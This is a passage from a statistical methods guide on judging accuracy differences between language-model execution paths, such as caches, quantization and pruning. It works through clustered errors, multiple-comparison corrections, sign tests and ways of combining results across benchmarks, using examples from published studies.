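The last column shows the effective number of questions, which is the number of questions divided by the squared ratio of the two errors. Grouping hardly changes this number for RACE-H, but for DROP it is only about a ninth of the actual number of questions.

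These errors are for single scores, but the same formula applies to the differences between two execution paths. Those differences may be less alike within a group because the difficulty of the passage cancels. However, a server that reuses the cached passage for every question about it carries the same rounding errors into each answer, so flips could still cluster by passage. The analyst can measure this effect by computing the clustered error of the differences.

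When seeds are nested within questions and questions within passages, the test should group results by passage, the largest unit. Flipping the sign of a whole passage's accuracy difference, or resampling whole passages, accounts for the dependence among the questions and seeds inside it.

Resampling whole groups of related questions works well only when there are many groups. Qiu tested it on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each grade-school problem by changing names and numbers in a template. A score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. An interval that ignored the templates then contained the true score 51 percent of the time instead of the intended 95 percent. Resampling whole templates raised this to only 85 percent, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates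 vary. On a programming benchmark with all 40 tasks from a single code repository, intervals from resampling repositories never contained the true score, because there was only one repository.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. With 11 to 20 groups, it puts the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5 percent test at 8 to 12 percent. When a benchmark has fewer than 50 groups, Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples, this restored coverage to 93–98 percent for single-attempt scores.

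The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro are too few for clustered errors, but they may not need them. If the benchmark always covers the same subjects in the same proportions, the subject mix is part of what it measures and does not vary from one draw to the next. Qiu showed the effect of keeping the mix fixed, using 500 competition problems sorted into 35 categories by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals contained the true score 58 percent of the time when each sample came from only 12 of the categories, and 99 percent of the time when every sample kept the same mix. Questions that share a passage do need clustered errors, because another version of the same reading test would use other passages.

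## Correcting for many comparisons

A study that runs many tests at the 5 percent threshold has more than a 5 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Chodavarapu and Xu tested nine conditions. If the two paths were equally good in all nine and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent. Under the same assumptions, the chance would be 58 percent for the 17 comparisons in the main results table of Kübler and colleagues.

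Tests that share questions or a baseline are usually correlated, so their false alarms tend to occur together. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19 percent of 2,000 simulations, which is less than the 26 percent expected from six independent tests but nearly four times the intended 5 percent.

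### Two ways to count false alarms

Rejecting a null hypothesis means calling the gap significant. The family-wise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in a family of comparisons.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient measure than the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. The false discovery rate is the share of rejected null hypotheses that are true, averaged over repetitions of the whole study. The share counts as zero when the analyst rejects nothing. If every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is an error, so the share is either zero or one and the two rates are equal. If some gaps are real, the false discovery rate is usually lower, so a procedure that controls only this rate can reject more hypotheses.

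Whether to control the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate depends on how much damage a single error would do. Benjamini and Hochberg argue that the family-wise rate matters when one false rejection would probably make the overall conclusion wrong. This applies to a ranking of nine models, because one wrong step makes the ranking wrong. An engineer who screens fifty engine settings and reruns the suspicious ones on fresh questions can accept a few false leads, so controlling the false discovery rate is enough.

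### The procedures

Let m be the number of tests and α the error rate to be controlled, here 0.05.

For m tests, the Bonferroni correction rejects every null hypothesis whose p-value is at most α/m. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. There are at most m true null hypotheses, and each is rejected with probability at most α/m, so the chance of at least one false rejection is at most α, whether or not the tests are correlated.

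Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, relaxed the threshold step by step:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger than that, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise reject that null hypothesis and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after it with α/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Do not reject that null hypothesis or any that come after it.

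Holm's procedure also controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence among the p-values. Suppose k of the null hypotheses are true. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of their p-values is α/k or lower is at most α. If all k p-values are above α/k, the procedure rejects none of these hypotheses. When it reaches the first of them in the sorted list, all k are still undecided, so the threshold is at most α/k and the procedure stops.

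Every threshold in Holm's procedure is at least α/m, so it rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more. Holm gives an example with ten independent tests, of which four have no effect, four have very large effects and two have moderate ones. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44 percent of the time, while Holm's procedure detects both 57 percent of the time. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, called Holm's procedure "uniformly better" and suggested that researchers neglected it because its original form gave only rejections, not adjusted p-values.

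The procedure of Benjamini and Hochberg controls the false discovery rate and works from the other end of the list:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them from 1 to m.
2. Give the i-th p-value the threshold α × i/m.
3. Starting from the largest p-value, find the first one that is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, even if some of them are above their own thresholds.

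The original proof assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence that includes comparisons of many treatments with one control, such as several quantized versions of a model with the same baseline. For any other dependence, they divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 3.44 for 17 tests. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes this version as much more conservative.

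### Seventeen comparisons, worked through

Kübler and colleagues' table covers four baseline models. Four of its 17 rows are theoretically lossless changes, such as a rerun or a different GPU, and the other 13 are quantized or pruned versions. Each row has a one-sided p-value from McNemar's test on all benchmark questions pooled. These are the eight smallest p-values, with their Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0029 for every row.

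| Rank | Configuration | Loss (points) | p | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama 70B, 4-bit weights | 39.46 | printed as 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 2 | Llama 8B base model, pruned | 2.59 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.0031 | 0.0059 |
| 3 | Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0033 | 0.0088 |
| 4 | Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 0.000013 | 0.0036 | 0.0118 |
| 5 | Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 | 0.000013 | 0.0038 | 0.0147 |
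| 6 | Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 0.000017 | 0.0042 | 0.0176 |
| 7 | Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 | 0.0251 | 0.0045 | 0.0206 |
| 8 | Llama 70B, 8-bit floating point | 0.20 | 0.0633 | 0.0050 | 0.0235 |

The other nine p-values are between 0.21 and 0.92. All three procedures reject the same six null hypotheses. The 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit cache has the seventh-smallest p-value, and none of the procedures rejects its null hypothesis. Its adjusted p-value, the smallest error rate at which a procedure would reject that hypothesis, is 0.43 with Bonferroni, 0.28 with Holm and 0.061 with Benjamini-Hochberg.

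A simpler calculation also shows why 0.025 is weak evidence here. Suppose the top six losses are real and the other eleven configurations are exactly as good as their baselines. If the eleven tests were independent, at least one of their p-values would be 0.025 or lower about one time in four.

### Is the family one row or the whole table?

One of the paper's main claims depends on this seventh row. Kübler and colleagues write in their abstract that losses of 0.3 percent "can be confidently attributed to actual degradations rather than noise". The smallest loss that remains significant after correction across the table is 0.61 points.

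Kübler and colleagues apply no correction across rows. A good argument for this is that each row concerns a separate question. A company that wants to run this 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit cache needs to know whether that change reduces accuracy, and the number of other models in the table is irrelevant to its decision. For that company, 0.025 is the right p-value. The same change clearly reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy, which makes a loss on the larger one more plausible.

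The sentence in the abstract differs because it is about what the method can detect in general. The 70B cache row supports it only because that row has the smallest loss among those with a pooled p-value below 0.05, and nobody could know which row that would be before the results were in. The family for this claim is therefore every row that could have been the one cited. The uncorrected test is right for the company's decision, but the general claim needs the correction, and the result no longer supports it once the correction is applied.

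The verdict on this row changes with the family:

| Family | Tests | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This comparison alone | 1 | significant | significant | significant |
| 8-bit cache on the two Llama models | 2 | not (threshold 0.0250) | significant | significant |
| The four versions of the 70B model | 4 | not | not (threshold 0.0250) | significant |
| All 13 quantized or pruned versions | 13 | not | not | significant (threshold 0.0269) |
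| The same without the 70B model in 4 bits | 12 | not | not | not (threshold 0.0250) |
| All 17 rows | 17 | not | not | not (threshold 0.0206) |

The verdicts for 12 and 13 tests show a weakness of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The 4-bit version of the 70B model lost 39 points, and Kübler and colleagues suspect a software bug. Including this row makes the unrelated cache result significant, because each very small p-value raises the thresholds for the others. Adding the four lossless controls makes it non-significant again. Someone who chooses the family of tests after seeing the p-values could therefore make the cache result significant or non-significant.

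Each row also involves three tests, because Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways. They call a configuration degraded if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. They acknowledge that the Bonferroni argument guarantees only that this rule's error rate is at most 15 percent, though the rate in their simulations was lower. For the 70B cache the p-values are 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. A strict correction for three tests requires one of them to be below 0.0167, so the result is not significant even before correcting for the other 16 rows. It is significant only if the analysis plan named a single test in advance and that test was one of the two with a p-value below 0.05.

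### Where the procedures disagree

The 17 rows hide the differences between the procedures because the p-values are either tiny or unconvincing. The nine conditions of Chodavarapu and Xu show them better. The published scores set an upper limit on each p-value if every question counts only once, so that repeated seeds add no evidence:

| Condition | Largest possible p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
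|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, top-k | 0.00001 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Mistral, greedy | 0.00004 | 0.0056 | 0.0063 | 0.0111 |
| Gemma, top-k | 0.0009 | 0.0056 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 |
| Mistral, top-p | 0.0018 | 0.0056 | 0.0083 | 0.0222 |
| LLaMA-2, top-k | 0.0086 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0278 |
| Gemma, top-p | 0.0135 | 0.0056 | 0.0125 | 0.0333 |
| LLaMA-2, greedy | 0.14 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 | 0.0389 |
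| LLaMA-2, top-p | 0.17 | 0.0056 | 0.0250 | 0.0444 |
| Gemma, greedy | 0.75 | 0.0056 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Even with these worst-case values, Bonferroni rejects four null hypotheses, Holm five and Benjamini-Hochberg six. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure rejects the same five as Holm. Holm's procedure needs no assumption about how the nine tests depend on one another, so the result it adds to Bonferroni's four, LLaMA-2 with top-k sampling, is also safe.

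The choice of which error rate to control can make a larger difference. Chandrahas tested all 36 pairs among nine models on a public benchmark. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Their raw p-values are between about 0.018 and 0.029, according to an ordinary unpaired calculation from the published accuracies. Holm's procedure tests these three last and compares the smallest with 0.05/3 = 0.0167, which it exceeds. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would call all 36 gaps significant because the largest p-value is below 0.05. Both results are valid, since Holm's procedure limits the chance of any error in the ranking and Benjamini-Hochberg allows about one pair in twenty to be wrong.

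### How to choose the family

A workable rule is to put tests in one family if their results support the same claim. Benjamini and Hochberg discuss a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 40 hypotheses, which they divide by subject into four families. One family has 15 hypotheses about cardiac and other events after treatment. In that family, the comparison of deaths had a p-value of 0.0095, which is significant at the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.0133 but not at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

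The claim that the cache changes accuracy on some of these three models has a family of three tests, one per model. The claim that an engine is safe to use has a family that covers every model and benchmark on which someone might find a loss. Two separate claims can have separate families, each controlled at 5 percent, but the chance of an error in at least one family is then up to 10 percent.

The family of tests to correct for includes those that go unreported. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs, although only eight appear in the ranking. Chodavarapu and Xu do not state the size of their family, which could determine whether their result for LLaMA-2 with top-p sampling is significant. Even if all 3,500 runs were independent, that result's p-value could be as high as 0.005. A p-value of 0.005 would pass a Bonferroni correction for the nine accuracy tests but fail one for the 18 comparisons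 in their power analysis, where the threshold is 0.0028.

Declaring the family of comparisons before the experiment avoids most of these arguments. In *Cache or Denoise Less?*, Gupta and Pow (2026) compared ways of speeding up a robot-control model, including caches that reuse outdated results for several steps. They applied Holm's correction to McNemar tests of eleven primary comparisons and labelled all other tests uncorrected and exploratory. Only three of the eleven remained significant, all involving the same model version and a cache refreshed on every eighth call. In two of these, a simpler method without a cache beat the original cache by 32 points and an adjusted version of the cache by 14.

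*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a similar separation in tests of compressed caches on 1,119 grade-school problems. It reports two preregistered tests of a scheme that distributes cache memory according to measured cost. It labels a third comparison, between uniform compression and an exact cache, as secondary, and states that its confidence intervals are post hoc and not adjusted for multiple comparisons. Such exploratory results are useful for deciding what to test next on new questions.

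### Using the correlation between tests

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence among the tests, so they are stricter than necessary when tests overlap heavily. If two tests always gave the same result, the second would add no risk of a false alarm, and halving the threshold would reduce power unnecessarily.

Holm calculated how much stricter Bonferroni is than necessary when nine treatments are compared with one control, with four observations in each group. Dunnett's method, which accounts for the shared control, calls a treatment different if its gap is more than 2.54 standard errors from zero, while Bonferroni requires 2.71.

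Dunnett's method assumes normally distributed data. A permutation test of the largest statistic uses the correlation without that assumption. For several paths compared with one baseline on the same questions, it works as follows:

1. For each path, divide the gap from the baseline by its standard error, and drop the sign if the test is two-sided.
2. Draw a random sign for each question and multiply the question's differences on all paths by that sign.
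3. Recompute the statistic for every path and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. A path's corrected p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest simulated statistic is at least as large as the path's real one, with the real data counted as one repetition.

Comparing each path with the largest simulated value corrects for the number of paths tested. Using the same sign across paths preserves their correlation, because paths that fail on the same questions in the real data also move together in every simulation. Two identical paths produce identical statistics, so adding the second does not change the maximum or make the correction stricter. With several paths, the error rate is approximate and depends on having enough flips.

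Kübler and colleagues use the same idea for the largest drop among several benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own questions, so they simulate the benchmarks independently and have no correlation to use. They could have corrected across the ten versions of the 8-billion-parameter model with less loss of power than Bonferroni by applying the method with one sign per question across all ten.

### What correction costs

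Correction can make significance impossible when there are few flips. The exact two-sided test needs at least six flips to reach significance, and a Bonferroni correction for nine tests raises that minimum to nine. Holm's procedure keeps the nine-flip minimum for the smallest p-value but relaxes the significance threshold for the rest.

With more flips, the cost is a lower chance of detecting a real bias. Suppose one path wins each flip with probability 75 percent and the comparison has 40 flips:

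| Tests in the family | Split needed (exact, two-sided, Bonferroni) | Chance of detecting the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 to 13 | 90% |
| 3 | 28 to 12 | 82% |
| 9 | 30 to 10 | 58% |
| 50 | 31 to 9 | 44% |

The loss of power is the best reason to keep the main family small. In this example, testing three models with greedy decoding and treating the sampled runs as exploratory loses 8 points of power, while putting all nine conditions in the main family loses 32.

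Correction also makes real losses much harder to detect on large benchmarks. Suppose the 8-bit cache really lowers the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.29 points, the loss that Kübler and colleagues measured. With their number of questions and flips, a single one-sided test at 5 percent would detect the loss about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent after Bonferroni correction for 17 tests. A non-significant result after correction is therefore weak evidence that the 8-bit cache is harmless.

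### What correction cannot repair

Every correction assumes the individual p-values are valid. If they are too small to begin with, dividing the threshold by nine or even 400 may not help.

**Copied observations.** The p-value of 0.0001 that comes from counting the 3-to-9 split five times would pass a Bonferroni correction for 400 tests.

Correcting for many comparisons does not fix a faulty scorer. Verma graded identical answers with different extraction rules and got a 35.78-point spread in accuracy, which would survive any correction. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* reports that one of its own accuracy differences is sensitive to how the program extracts the answer.

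The 70B model with 4-bit weights has the smallest p-value of the 17 comparisons, with accuracy falling from 57.15 to 17.70 percent. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in vLLM because they found a much less severe drop when they spot-checked the same weights in Transformers. The result passes the strictest correction, but it would be misleading as a measure of the accuracy lost by using 4-bit weights.

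Suppose an engineer tries 20 settings that don't affect accuracy and reports only the one with the smallest p-value. If the tests are independent, that p-value will be below 0.05 in 64 percent of such searches. Readers can't correct for this unless they know about the other 19 tests, because correcting for a single test leaves the p-value unchanged.

Dropping tests after the fact can have the same effect. Chodavarapu and Xu excluded two comparisons between decoding strategies from their main claims because their "achieved power" was low. If they calculated that power from the observed scores, as the term usually implies, small gaps would have low power, so the rule would remove the least significant comparisons. Correcting for the 16 that remain would not account for this selection.

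## Judging gaps that all point the same way

The cached path scored higher in eight of the nine conditions that Chodavarapu and Xu tested, and they treat this agreement as evidence in itself. Agreement can be stronger evidence than any single gap. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) imagines an algorithm that beats another on 1,000 data sets, each time by too little to be significant. Luck could explain any one of those wins but hardly all 1,000. The argument works only if the comparisons are independent, but comparisons between execution paths often share a model, a question set or a baseline run.

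### The sign test

The sign test counts how many gaps favour each path and ignores their sizes. If the paths are equally good, each condition is as likely to favour one as the other, so the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The calculation is the same as in McNemar's exact test, but it counts conditions instead of flips.

Nine tosses of a fair coin have 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. One outcome has nine heads and nine outcomes have exactly eight, so the probability of eight or more heads is 10/512. Doubling this to include eight or more tails gives 20/512, or 0.039. If the nine conditions were independent, the agreement would be significant at the 5 percent level.

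Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test as a stronger alternative because it also takes into account how the gaps rank by size. It ranks the gaps from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks on each side. The only gap that favours the uncached path, Gemma's 0.2 points under greedy decoding, is also the smallest, so that side's rank sum is 1 out of 45. Only two of the 512 possible combinations of signs give that side a sum of 1 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 4/512, or 0.008.

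Demšar also criticises the common habit of counting only the wins that are significant on their own. This draws an arbitrary line at 0.05 and discards the small but consistent differences that make agreement informative. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call this practice unacceptable in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviewers of medical trials. They accept counting how many effects point each way when nothing better is available, but warn that these counts ignore the size of each effect and of each study.

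### Nine conditions from three models

Both p-values, 0.039 and 0.008, are calculated as if the nine conditions were independent, but the conditions are three models, each run with three decoding strategies on the same 700 questions. If Mistral happens to score higher with the cached path on these questions under greedy decoding, it probably does under top-k sampling too.

Under McKenzie and Brennan's rule for such cases, each independent unit contributes one result. Demšar takes the sample size to be the number of data sets, however many runs each one received. If the model is the unit here, averaging each model's three gaps gives 1.5 points for LLaMA-2, 4.2 for Mistral and 1.5 for Gemma. All three averages favour the cached path, so a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2/8, or 0.25, the smallest possible with three models. The test needs at least six models, all agreeing, to get below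 0.05.

Counting by model treats a model's three gaps as always having the same sign, and counting by condition treats them as unrelated. The gaps are probably somewhere in between. If the three models are independent, the chance of eight or more conditions agreeing rises from 0.039 to 0.25 as the gaps within each model become more alike. The models also share their questions, prompt and generation code, which could raise the chance further.

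Mistral's greedy gap is far larger than chance would explain, even when each question counts once, and the p-value of 0.25 does not cancel that evidence because it comes from a test of a different question. McNemar's test on Mistral treats the questions as the random sample and shows that this model, run by this code, would also score higher on similar problems with the cache enabled. The sign test by model treats the models as the sample and tests whether cached inference tends to help models in general. Chodavarapu and Xu advise operators of other systems to expect systematic differences, but they have only three observations to support a claim that broad.

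### One noisy baseline can tilt every comparison

The dependence is stronger when an experimenter compares many configurations with a single baseline run. If that run scores low by chance, every configuration looks better than it should.

If nine configurations and the baseline are equally accurate and equally noisy, and no scores tie, the baseline is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the scores are ranked. All nine gaps are positive if it comes last, eight if it comes second to last, and none if it comes first. The number of positive gaps is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9. Eight or more gaps have the same sign when that number is 0, 1, 8 or 9, which happens 40 percent of the time without any bias. The sign test gives a chance of 3.9 percent.

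Kübler and colleagues compared four theoretically lossless changes with one baseline run, and all four scored slightly higher. By the ranking argument, the baseline would be the lowest or highest of five equally noisy runs 40 percent of the time, whereas four coin tosses all agree only 12.5 percent of the time. One of the four changes was the same command run again, so it could just as well have been the baseline. Compared with that rerun, two of the other four runs scored higher and two scored lower.

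The ranking result follows from correlation between the gaps. Each gap is a configuration's score minus the baseline's, so half of its variance comes from the baseline and any two gaps have a correlation of 0.5. Other degrees of correlation inflate agreement less or more. If nine gaps follow normal distributions centred on zero and every pair has the same correlation, the chance that at least eight agree in sign is as follows:

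| Correlation between any two gaps | Chance that eight or nine of nine agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 (shared baseline) | 40% |
| 0.8 | 65% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the false-alarm rate. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) proves that, for normal data with equal correlations, any positive correlation makes the sign test reject a true null hypothesis too often at every threshold below 25 percent.

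The 40 percent figure is exact for a shared baseline with equal noise. It is only an illustration for the cache study, because Chodavarapu and Xu made a separate uncached run in each condition. Their gaps are still correlated, since a question that favours the cached path in one condition may favour it in others. The saved grades are enough to measure this correlation for any two conditions, by correlating their per-question differences (cached grade minus uncached grade) across questions.

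The saved grades also allow a direct test of the agreement. Like the permutation test of the largest statistic, it draws one random sign per question and applies it to that question's differences in all nine conditions. Each repetition counts how many of the nine gaps point in the more common direction, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which at least eight agree. With a shared baseline, the program should instead shuffle each question's ten grades among the ten runs. The average of the nine gaps is usually a better statistic than the count, because it gives a gap of 4.8 points more weight than one of 0.2.

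*Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) offers two tests of whether several quantities share a sign. Both can be used when only the estimates are available, however those estimates are correlated. According to the paper, only one earlier test handled both arbitrary correlation and any number of quantities.

### Mixed signs can hide a clear loss

Counting signs can also make a real gap look like noise. The 8-bit cache on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 0.79 points over 25,282 questions, with a pooled one-sided p-value of 0.000017. The flips by benchmark look much less decisive. In this table a negative loss is a gain:

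| Benchmark | Questions | b | c | Loss (points) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 5,761 | 250 | 234 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1,192 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.56 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0.56 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 448 | 347 | 2.02 | 0.0002 |
| MMLU-Pro (14 academic subjects) | 12,032 | 479 | 393 | 0.71 | 0.002 |
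| MUSR (reasoning over stories) | 756 | 16 | 20 | −0.53 | 0.80 |

The 8-bit cache lost on three benchmarks, tied on two and won on one. The sign test on the four untied benchmarks gives a two-sided p-value of 0.63. Demšar's rule of splitting ties evenly gives four losses out of six and a p-value of 0.69, so the directions alone show no pattern.

The sign test weights each benchmark equally, so a net result of four questions on MUSR, which has 36 flips, cancels one of 86 on MMLU-Pro, which has 872. The pooled test weights each flip equally, so MATH and MMLU-Pro, which together account for 187 of the 199 questions of net loss, dominate the result.

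Unequal effects can even make the sign test point the wrong way. Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, shows that the coin-toss model generally no longer holds once some effects are real, because each study then has its own chance of a positive result. In one of his examples, ten of twelve studies have a small real benefit and a 55 percent chance of a positive result, while the other two have a harmful effect and a 5 percent chance. The two-sided sign test then gives a significant result for harm 2.5 percent of the time and for benefit only 0.5 percent of the time. He calls these scenarios extreme. Benchmarks of very different sizes create the same kind of imbalance, because the sign of a gap is nearly random on a small benchmark and nearly certain on a large one.

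### Three ways to combine benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues propose three tests for combining results across benchmarks. All three share the null hypothesis that the optimized model is as accurate as the baseline on every benchmark. They differ in the kind of accuracy loss they detect best.

The pooled test sums b and c over all benchmarks and applies the one-sided McNemar test to the totals. Its result does not depend on how the questions are divided into benchmarks. However, a large benchmark with no real loss adds flips in both directions, which makes a loss elsewhere harder to detect.

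The largest-drop test checks for a loss on a single benchmark. It computes the loss on each benchmark in standard errors, (b − c)/√(b + c), and keeps the largest value. For the 8-bit cache, that value is 3.58, on MATH. Because the largest of six values exceeds any given level more often than a single value does, the test simulates the null hypothesis. Each round splits every benchmark's flips by fair coin tosses and records the largest value. The p-value, 0.0009, is the share of rounds in which the largest value is at least 3.58.

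Excluding MATH, where the GPU count also differed, the largest drop is 2.91 standard errors, on MMLU-Pro. The p-value for a drop that large among five benchmarks is about 0.01.

Fisher's method combines the separate p-values by adding their natural logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2. If the T benchmarks are independent and there is no accuracy loss on any of them, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. For the six p-values in the table, the result is about 35, which with 12 degrees of freedom gives a combined p-value of 0.0004.

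A significant result from Fisher's method is evidence of a loss on at least one benchmark. McKenzie and Brennan point out that a single study can be enough to produce such a result, and that the result doesn't show how large the effect is. The method also requires independent p-values, so it suits six benchmarks with different questions but not the nine conditions of the cache study, which all use the same 700 questions.

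Kübler and colleagues compared the tests on simulated data with one to 20 benchmarks. Each benchmark had between 500 and 10,000 questions, of which 10 percent flipped on average, and they ran 1,000 experiments for each setting. When there was no accuracy loss on any benchmark, each of the three tests raised a false alarm in about 5 percent of experiments or fewer. Fisher's method was slightly too strict with many benchmarks, because p-values from small numbers of flips can take only certain values.

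The tests differed in power. When every benchmark had a slight loss, with 52 percent of its flips going against the optimized model, the pooled test detected it most often. When only one benchmark had a loss, with 58 percent of its flips going that way, the largest-drop test did best. Fisher's method came between them in both cases. For six benchmarks of 525 flips each, which is the average size in these simulations, a normal approximation gives a sense of the differences:

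| Where the loss is | Pooled test | Largest-drop test |
|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks, 52% of flips | 73% | 36% |
| One benchmark, 58% of flips | 44% | 90% |

The percentages in the last two columns are the chances of detecting the loss at the 5 percent threshold.

### A model that only two of the three tests flag

No single test is best in every case, so Kübler and colleagues flag a configuration if any of the three tests flags it. In practice, this rule's false alarm rate is below its 15 percent limit, because the three tests use the same flips and often raise false alarms together.

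One configuration shows what the rule can do. It is the 8-billion-parameter model with its weights in 8 bits and its intermediate results in 16, which the paper labels w8a16. Here it is next to the 8-bit cache:

| Test | 8-bit cache | w8a16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.000017 | 0.21 |
| Largest drop | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Fisher | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

Over all questions, w8a16 lost 0.11 points, with 577 flips against it and 549 in its favour. The rule still flags it, mainly because of GPQA, where the flips split 17 to 4 against it, and to a lesser extent MUSR, where they split 10 to 3. These two benchmarks have 34 of the 1,126 flips. On MMLU-Pro, which has 301 flips, w8a16 scored higher than the baseline.

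It is unclear whether w8a16 really does worse on graduate-level science (GPQA). Its p-values stay significant after a correction for the three tests, because 0.013 is below 0.05/3 = 0.0167, but not after a further correction for the ten versions of this model in the table, which raises the smallest to about 0.40. Other versions do not support a loss on GPQA either. A version with both weights and intermediate results in 8 bits split 27 to 24, and one with 4-bit weights split 49 to 42. If 8-bit weights harmed the model's science answers, these coarser versions should probably show it too. The version with everything in 8 bits did lose on MUSR, by 20 to 10, so a small loss there is more plausible. It would be sensible to run w8a16 on new questions of both kinds.

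An analyst can avoid the ambiguity by choosing one test in the analysis plan. The pooled test is the natural choice for a cache setting, because rounding affects every question in the same way, whatever its benchmark. The largest-drop test suits a change that might break one ability but not others, such as a shorter context limit, which would mostly hurt tasks with long inputs or answers. The results of the largest-drop test and Fisher's method depend on how the benchmarks are divided, so the plan should fix the division too.

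### Estimating the average gap and its spread

The pooled test measures the accuracy loss on one mix of questions, almost half of them from MMLU-Pro. Users of the model will have a different mix, so they need to know the average loss across kinds of question and how much it varies between kinds.

A random-effects analysis estimates both. It assumes that each benchmark has its own true loss, drawn from a distribution with an unknown average and spread. The measured losses vary because the true losses differ and because a limited number of flips adds noise. The analysis subtracts the expected noise from the observed variation and attributes the rest to real differences. It then averages the measured losses, giving more weight to the more precise ones, but its weights are more equal than those from pooling.

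A standard version of this calculation gives an average loss of 0.55 points across the six benchmarks in the 8-bit cache table, with a 95 percent interval from −0.1 to 1.2. The true losses have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.5 points between benchmarks. The prediction interval, which is the range of plausible true losses on a new benchmark, runs from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 2.2. McKenzie and Brennan recommend considering this interval when effects differ between studies. The pooled test establishes a loss on the questions tested, but six benchmarks are too few to predict the loss on a new one precisely.

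The same approach works for the cache study, with models in place of benchmarks. The three models' average gaps of 1.5, 4.2 and 1.5 points have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With three observations, the 95 percent interval for the mean runs from −1.4 to 6.2 points, and the p-value is 0.11. Treating the nine conditions as independent gives the same mean but a p-value of about 0.002. A fourth model's gap could be anywhere from −5 to 10 points. These calculations assume that gaps are roughly normally distributed across models, which three models are too few to check.

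With per-question grades, a mixed-effects regression does all of this in one step. For the cache study, the outcome is the cached grade minus the uncached grade, averaged over seeds, and the formula in the R package lme4 would be

`difference ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|model:decoding) + (1|question) + (1|question:model)`

The `1` is the average gap. The next two terms let the gap vary between models and between decoding strategies within a model, and the last two allow for questions on which one path does better in every condition or in every run of one model. Mandujano Reyes treats the models as fixed because the aim there is to rank those particular models. Here the models are a sample, so the variation between them has to widen the interval around the average gap. With only three models, there is a real risk of a singular fit, which would make the interval far too narrow.

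*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies a larger statistical model of this type to 29,923 pass-or-fail results from 54 language models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. A scaffold is the software that lets a language model act as an agent. One term measures how good a language model is on average, and another measures how much its performance depends on the benchmark. This dependence can change a ranking even when the averages stay the same. A comparison of several execution paths on many benchmarks could use the same structure, with paths in place of scaffolds.

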